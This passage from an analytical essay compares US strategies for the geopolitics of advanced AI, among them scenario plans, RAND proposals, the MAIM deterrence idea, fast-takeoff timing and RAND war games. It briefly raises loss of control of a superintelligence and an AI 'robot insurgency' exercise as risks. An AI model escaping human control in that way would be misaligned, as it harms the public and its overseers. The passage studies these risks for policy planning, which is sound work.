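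Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, published one such plan in *Foreign Affairs*, titled *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It sorts possible futures by three questions: whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight possible worlds.

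The best policy can differ greatly from one world to another. If superintelligence is coming, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as the government could enforce them and consider a new Manhattan Project. If AI levels off, copying is easy and China is racing, they would concentrate on spreading American systems abroad, and they think export controls might do harm. Computing power, energy, skilled people and allies would be useful in most worlds. They advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, then check which policies also work in the others, which ones the government could reverse, and which would do damage if officials had chosen the wrong world. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that a different world was developing.

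The scheme makes the work easier to divide, because forecasters can take the question about superintelligence and China specialists can take the one about racing, though the question about copying needs both groups. But the three probabilities shouldn't be estimated separately and then multiplied, because the answer to one question can affect another. Suppose the chance of superintelligence is 30%, the chance that copying is hard is 50%, and the chance that China races is 50%. Multiplying these gives the most dangerous world a probability of 7.5%. But Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the US reached superintelligence. If the chance of racing in that case is 90%, the probability of the most dangerous world rises to 13.5%.

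Sullivan and Feldman do not separately ask whether anyone could control a superintelligence, the question Yudkowsky and Soares would put first. They discuss loss of control as a risk within several worlds, but would add "beneficial or dangerous" as its own question only once superintelligence was clearly within reach. That assumes there would still be time to change course.

Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, groups analysts rather than possible futures. Sprinters expect AGI soon and think that whoever gets it first will stay ahead, so they would put AI before every other long-term defence investment, even if that meant giving up a new fighter or submarine. Marathoners expect AI to change one industry after another. They think AGI won't arrive by 2030 and may never arrive, so they care more about adoption than about having the best model. Skeptics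 think AGI is decades away and would rather buy ships and long-range weapons.

Webster recommends the marathoners' approach for now, because the US could later spend more or less on AI as the evidence came in. The US could also prepare for a sprint, for example by laying the groundwork for an enormous data-centre campus. This hedge still includes the capability premise that AGI is unlikely soon. Webster wrote that in August 2025, and METR's measured time horizons have since grown much faster than their earlier trend. That makes the premise less safe, though it doesn't show that AGI is close.

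The two RAND proposals rely less on changing course later. Frelinger and Mueller want the US to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their Rideout strategy does not need a date for AGI, but it assumes defenders can find those countermeasures before the new weapons become decisive. That assumption would fail if a superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them.

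Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The US and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the US would improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind, and prepare its society for disruption. It would also hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities. The plan assumes that progress will be gradual and uneven, but he claims that it has "shock absorbers" if change comes more suddenly. This is plausible for the hardened facilities but less so for the promises, since a government that feared imminent defeat would have the strongest reason to break them.

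A state cannot hedge between some pairs of strategies. Mazarr wants AI facilities that nobody can disable, whereas MAIM works only if rivals can disable them. A state that tried to combine the two could end up with facilities protected too well to reassure its rivals but not well enough to survive an attack.

### If takeoff is fast

Critics of hedging can object that it fails when takeoff is fast, because the state needs time to notice the takeoff and respond. Suppose it needs six months to recognise that AI has begun to improve itself and 18 months to build what the sprinters recommend. Those two years would fit within a three-year takeoff but not a one-year takeoff. Preparing the sites and power supply beforehand might cut the 18 months to six, so that the whole response would just fit into a year.

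Six months may be optimistic. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test from traces of debris caught in paper filters. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that nothing comparable is likely to reveal the first superintelligence, and that people may accept only slowly that one exists. Webster, arguing against the skeptics, similarly warns that people recognise advances in AI late. This delay also counts against the marathoners, because they promise to speed up when the evidence arrives.

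Fast progress is too likely to ignore. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, and 28% to a slow one. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum (2025) quotes these figures and warns that the question's wording may have affected them, so they are rough. But even if the chance of the rapid scenario were half as high, there would still be a serious risk that a slow hedge would come too late.

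But failing in a fast takeoff is a reason to reject a policy only if another policy would do better there. MAIM also requires a rival to notice in time. Racing early might put a state ahead, but it would add dangers, and a moratorium would help only if states had agreed on it beforehand. The objection is strongest against plans to wait and then switch. It is weaker against measures already in place when takeoff begins, such as hardened data centres or an agreed way for Washington and Beijing to talk. Even then, nobody can be sure that defences built for today's threats would hold against a superintelligence. Jackson argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive one, but that would also take time.

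If Kreps is right that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, a hedge that prolonged it by going slowly would increase the risk she fears most. Mazarr would answer that better intelligence and mutual promises make misreading less likely, so the question to examine in their disagreement is how much those measures would help.

### What war games can show

War games can bring forecasters and strategists together and make them choose a policy. In the six RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, players first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked the government for help after passing a test that it said amounted to AGI.

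In the exercises, players who expected a first-mover advantage were more aggressive and more willing to risk stability with China. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The advice thus depended on these two beliefs. The exercises also showed how much the players needed technical help to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the company was right about its own model. A forecaster could question both claims, and an experienced official could say how long the government would take to respond.

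Organisers could go further and use a game to test a single premise. They could tell half the groups, chosen at random, that experts are sure AGI gives a lasting advantage, and tell the other half that experts are sure it doesn't. If both halves gave the same advice, the premise would matter less than people think. With only six groups, though, one forceful player could produce a difference that had nothing to do with the briefing.

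Games are much worse at showing how likely something is. In *Intelligence Rising*, players represent governments and AI companies in a race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments which see themselves falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. This gives some support to the premise that a frightened rival would strike, because it shows that people who have thought about the situation can find a strike reasonable. But it does not show how often real governments would strike, because the players risk nothing by attacking and the organisers decide how well an attack works. Small samples are also a problem. If no government attacked in six runs of a game, the true rate of attacks in that game could still be as high as 39% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

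The scenario can also influence what players recommend. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players of another RAND exercise wanted better analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan, all in place before the crisis. These recommendations agree with Frelinger and Mueller's strategy and with Mazarr's, but they are weak support for either. People who have just struggled through a simulated attack will wish they had prepared for it, and the exercise did not make them weigh the cost of preparing against other government spending.

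When forecasters help run a game, their view of takeoff can decide the result before anyone makes a move. An umpire who expects AI to improve tenfold in a year will leave the players no time to negotiate, while one who expects that to take ten years will make waiting look wise. Playing the same scenario under both umpires would show how much of the outcome came from the players' decisions and how much from the umpire's forecast.
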